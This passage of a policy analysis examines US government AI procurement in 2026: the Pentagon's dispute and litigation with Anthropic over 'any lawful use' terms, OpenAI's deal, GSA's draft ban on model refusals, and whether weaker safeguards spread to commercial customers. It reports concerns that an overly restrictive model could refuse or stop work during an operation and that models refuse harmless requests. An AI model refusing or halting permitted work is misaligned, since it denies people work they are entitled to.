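Anthropic later returned to the federal market on a larger scale. GSA had ended the company's OneGov agreement after Trump's order, but eight months after the order, GSA and Anthropic announced the new discount, which also covers state and local governments. By then, about 500 government organizations were using Claude. Yet Anthropic warns investors in its share prospectus that selling to agencies is risky because the government's view of the company could change, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). That worry might lead a company to try harder to please officials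 or to avoid depending on them.

In the cost model, credentials and goodwill increase *G*. They give a developer more reason to accept federal terms, but no more reason to extend those terms to other customers when it can cheaply keep a separate version. For example, a developer could delete only the government's data even if the security clearance it gained were worth a billion dollars.

The objection applies more strongly to tests before release. A developer can't confine those tests to its government products, so it would have to weigh their full cost against everything it gains from government business. If goodwill is worth billions, a delay that costs $270 million looks acceptable, but it would be hard to justify for the revenue alone. Agencies would have the best chance of changing a developer's commercial models if they asked for a quick test of the shared model before anyone could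 use it. GSA's main AI terms don't include such a test.

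## Can government buying weaken developers' safeguards?

In 2026, the Pentagon and GSA both asked AI developers to remove restrictions. Yet proposals to spread safety practices through federal purchasing usually assume that agencies want more safety than other customers do.

Those restrictions were of two kinds. A *limit on permitted use* restricts what a customer may do with a model, for example by banning its use to run autonomous weapons. A *safeguard against dangerous capabilities* is meant to stop people from getting certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. Developers mostly write limits on use into contracts. They guard against dangerous capabilities by training models to refuse, filtering answers and testing models before release. An army could be allowed to use a model in any lawful operation while the model still refused to explain how to make nerve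 gas.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. According to an August 2026 ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon then told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

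On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each of the two restrictions. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Better models could eventually remove the first objection, but the second would remain until Congress changed the law. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

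Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

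Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. In it, Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its hostility in the press, and the risk that it would disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested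 there had been a misunderstanding. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Why did two courts disagree?

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
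|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on defence systems | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
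| Retaliation for Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |

The California case also covered Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, but Lin thought this argument rested mainly on the company's public criticism. She noted that officials were still discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin struck down the designation under the 2010 law and blocked the other two measures.

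The D.C. Circuit's majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The lack of a remote off switch didn't matter to the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model could shut down during an operation.

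Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover subversion and deception, not a company that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The majority's reading could also apply to safeguards against dangerous capabilities, even though the case was about permitted uses. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If a refusal counts as denying a product's function, whatever the motive, the Pentagon could argue that a model is a supply chain risk because it refuses questions about pathogens. The Pentagon made no such argument against Anthropic, and it would still have to show a risk to national security.

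Neither court required the Pentagon to buy Claude or to stop asking for "any lawful use". Lin wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. The disagreement was about how far the department could go in punishing a company that refused.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep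 Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors run, but civilian agencies can buy it.

### What did other developers accept?

OpenAI quickly took Anthropic's place. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle a few hours after the designation. OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols.

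OpenAI says it also has three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. However, Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* reports that the weapons limit applies only where law or policy requires human control. The limit might therefore shrink if the Pentagon relaxed its policy. An account in the AI Incident Database describes the published wording as offering little reassurance.

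OpenAI accepted weaker limits on use than Anthropic had but kept more technical control. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety systems, can update its classifiers, and says it does not supply models with the "guardrails off". Anthropic couldn't intervene once the Pentagon was running Claude Gov, so it relied on the contract to rule out the two uses. OpenAI was defending its own deal when it criticized other developers for reducing their guardrails and depending mainly on usage policies, but the criticism partly fits Claude Gov.

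A company that can update its classifiers while the military is using a model has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic did, so it is hard to explain the Pentagon's choice by technical risk alone. The D.C. Circuit's majority itself said that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Anthropic and OpenAI both changed what they offered the government, but neither appears to have rewritten its general usage policy to satisfy the Pentagon. Anthropic's looser policy covered only Pentagon work, and OpenAI's published terms concern the Pentagon's deployment. Google and xAI don't seem to have published comparable accounts of their military terms.

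### GSA's ban on refusals

On 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic, GSA issued a draft AI clause, according to LexBlog. It would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also stated that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Unlike the Pentagon's term, the clause would have applied to civilian agencies and governed the system's behaviour as well as the uses the contract permitted.

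The next sentence of the draft said that suppliers wouldn't have to retrain a model or alter its weights. A developer could therefore have kept refusals trained into the model, but not a separate filter that enforced the developer's own policy. This distinction applied regardless of how dangerous a request was. If one developer blocked questions about biological weapons with a filter and another did so through training, only the first would have had to change its product.

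The draft made no exception for dangerous capabilities. An attacker who stole a government account might ask for help with a biological weapon, even if few civil servants would. GSA evidently saw some value in guardrails, because the same draft required contractors to report changes that weakened them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected in comments filed with three other civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology. It argued that companies would have to disable guardrails they considered necessary. It also thought that a licence for any lawful purpose would protect the public poorly because the government interprets surveillance law loosely, and that officials could use routine bureaucratic data to punish people.

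EFF overstated the first point slightly, since trained refusals could have stayed. It also described the draft as an attempt to prevent a repeat of the Anthropic dispute. The timing is consistent with that, although the draft doesn't mention Anthropic.

GSA seems to have dropped the ban on refusals by June. It gave the clause a new title about safeguarding data, and CGP (2026), a coalition of government contractors, acknowledged that the revision addressed some of its concerns about scope. PubKGroup's list of the revised draft's main requirements includes data ownership, incident notices and foreign control, but not the ban. The ban is also missing from the main terms of the final clause described earlier. Both descriptions are summaries, though, and may have left out the ban because it was only one sentence long in the original.

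A weaker version of the problem may remain. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the final clause overrides any conflicting supplier policies or terms of service. A usage policy should still apply if it doesn't conflict with the clause, but a broad licence for government use could create a conflict even without an explicit ban on refusals.

### Who should decide which uses are acceptable?

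Hegseth argued that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives", should decide how the military fights. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a more practical argument. Thayer accepted that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but thought Judge Lin had overlooked the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product.

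As an example of that uncertainty, Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two restrictions. If that account is right, a commander would understandably object. Anthropic offered exceptions as a concession, but in an emergency they would have given the company more say over individual operations than a fixed rule would.

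Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic argued that a company can decline to sell a product for a particular use, and that the Pentagon can then buy from someone else. This argument is good when close substitutes exist, but weaker when one company has the only frontier model on classified systems, as Anthropic reportedly did.

The government's argument also depends on what "lawful" means. The executive branch often interprets the relevant law itself, and critics may not learn of its interpretation until much later. Congress could resolve this by setting limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Those limits would have the democratic authority that Hegseth wanted, and would apply whichever company supplied the model.

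The argument for control by elected officials is much weaker for safeguards against dangerous capabilities. The president's authority over lawful operations does not justify removing a filter that stops an intruder from getting help with a pathogen. Some agencies do need answers that a developer would refuse to give the public, but the developer can adjust each agency's access, as Anthropic did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

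### NSPM-11

Within days of the June executive order on frontier models, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which applies to agencies and does not bind companies directly. Tillipman reports that it instructs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor.

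Unlike an ordinary flow-down clause, NSPM-11 has agencies judge the company's conduct, which may be harder to confine to a government product. Suppose a developer waived its ban on autonomous weapons for the Pentagon but kept it for everyone else. The waiver would be enough if agencies considered only federal work, but the developer might also have to change its public policies if agencies considered those.

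The phrase "where lawful" allows for a legal challenge. Lin ruled that agencies couldn't cut off Anthropic to punish it for its speech, but the D.C. Circuit's decision gives the Pentagon a stronger position when a company refuses a contract term. The effect could begin before an agency ends any contract, because a contractor choosing between two similar models has reason to avoid the one whose developer is more likely to fall out with the Pentagon.

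### Do weaker safeguards spread to other customers?

In the cost model, looser limits on use should rarely spread. A developer can waive a restriction for one customer by changing a contract (low *D*), as Anthropic's separate Pentagon policy shows. Most businesses have no use for permission to run autonomous weapons, and offering it to everyone could damage a developer's reputation (high *q*).

A lower refusal rate could spread more easily, because many private customers also dislike it when models refuse harmless requests. A developer that built a less restrictive version for agencies might also be able to sell it to law firms or drug companies (negative *q*). If the developer instead retrained the model that all its customers share, they would all get the weaker safeguards at once. GSA's draft expressly avoided requiring such retraining.

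Contractors also reacted to the ban on Anthropic, mainly by looking for other suppliers. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that agency is not part of the military. Trade associations told the court that some members would have to re-engineer their government products to keep their Pentagon contracts. Replacing Claude spills over into the private market if a company also drops it from its commercial products, but this weakens safeguards only if the replacement model has weaker ones.

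Fear of government action could influence more developers than any contract term. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions could discourage open debate about the technology's risks. A developer that had watched the dispute might decide never to adopt a restriction that the Pentagon would dislike. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this, because there would be no old policy to compare with a new one.

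So far there is evidence that two developers have given the government looser terms, but no documented case of a federal demand leading a developer to weaken its safeguards for commercial customers. The "any lawful use" order is less than a year old, so this may change. The clearest evidence of such an effect would be a developer removing a restriction for the Pentagon and later dropping it from its general usage policy, especially if internal documents gave federal business as the reason.
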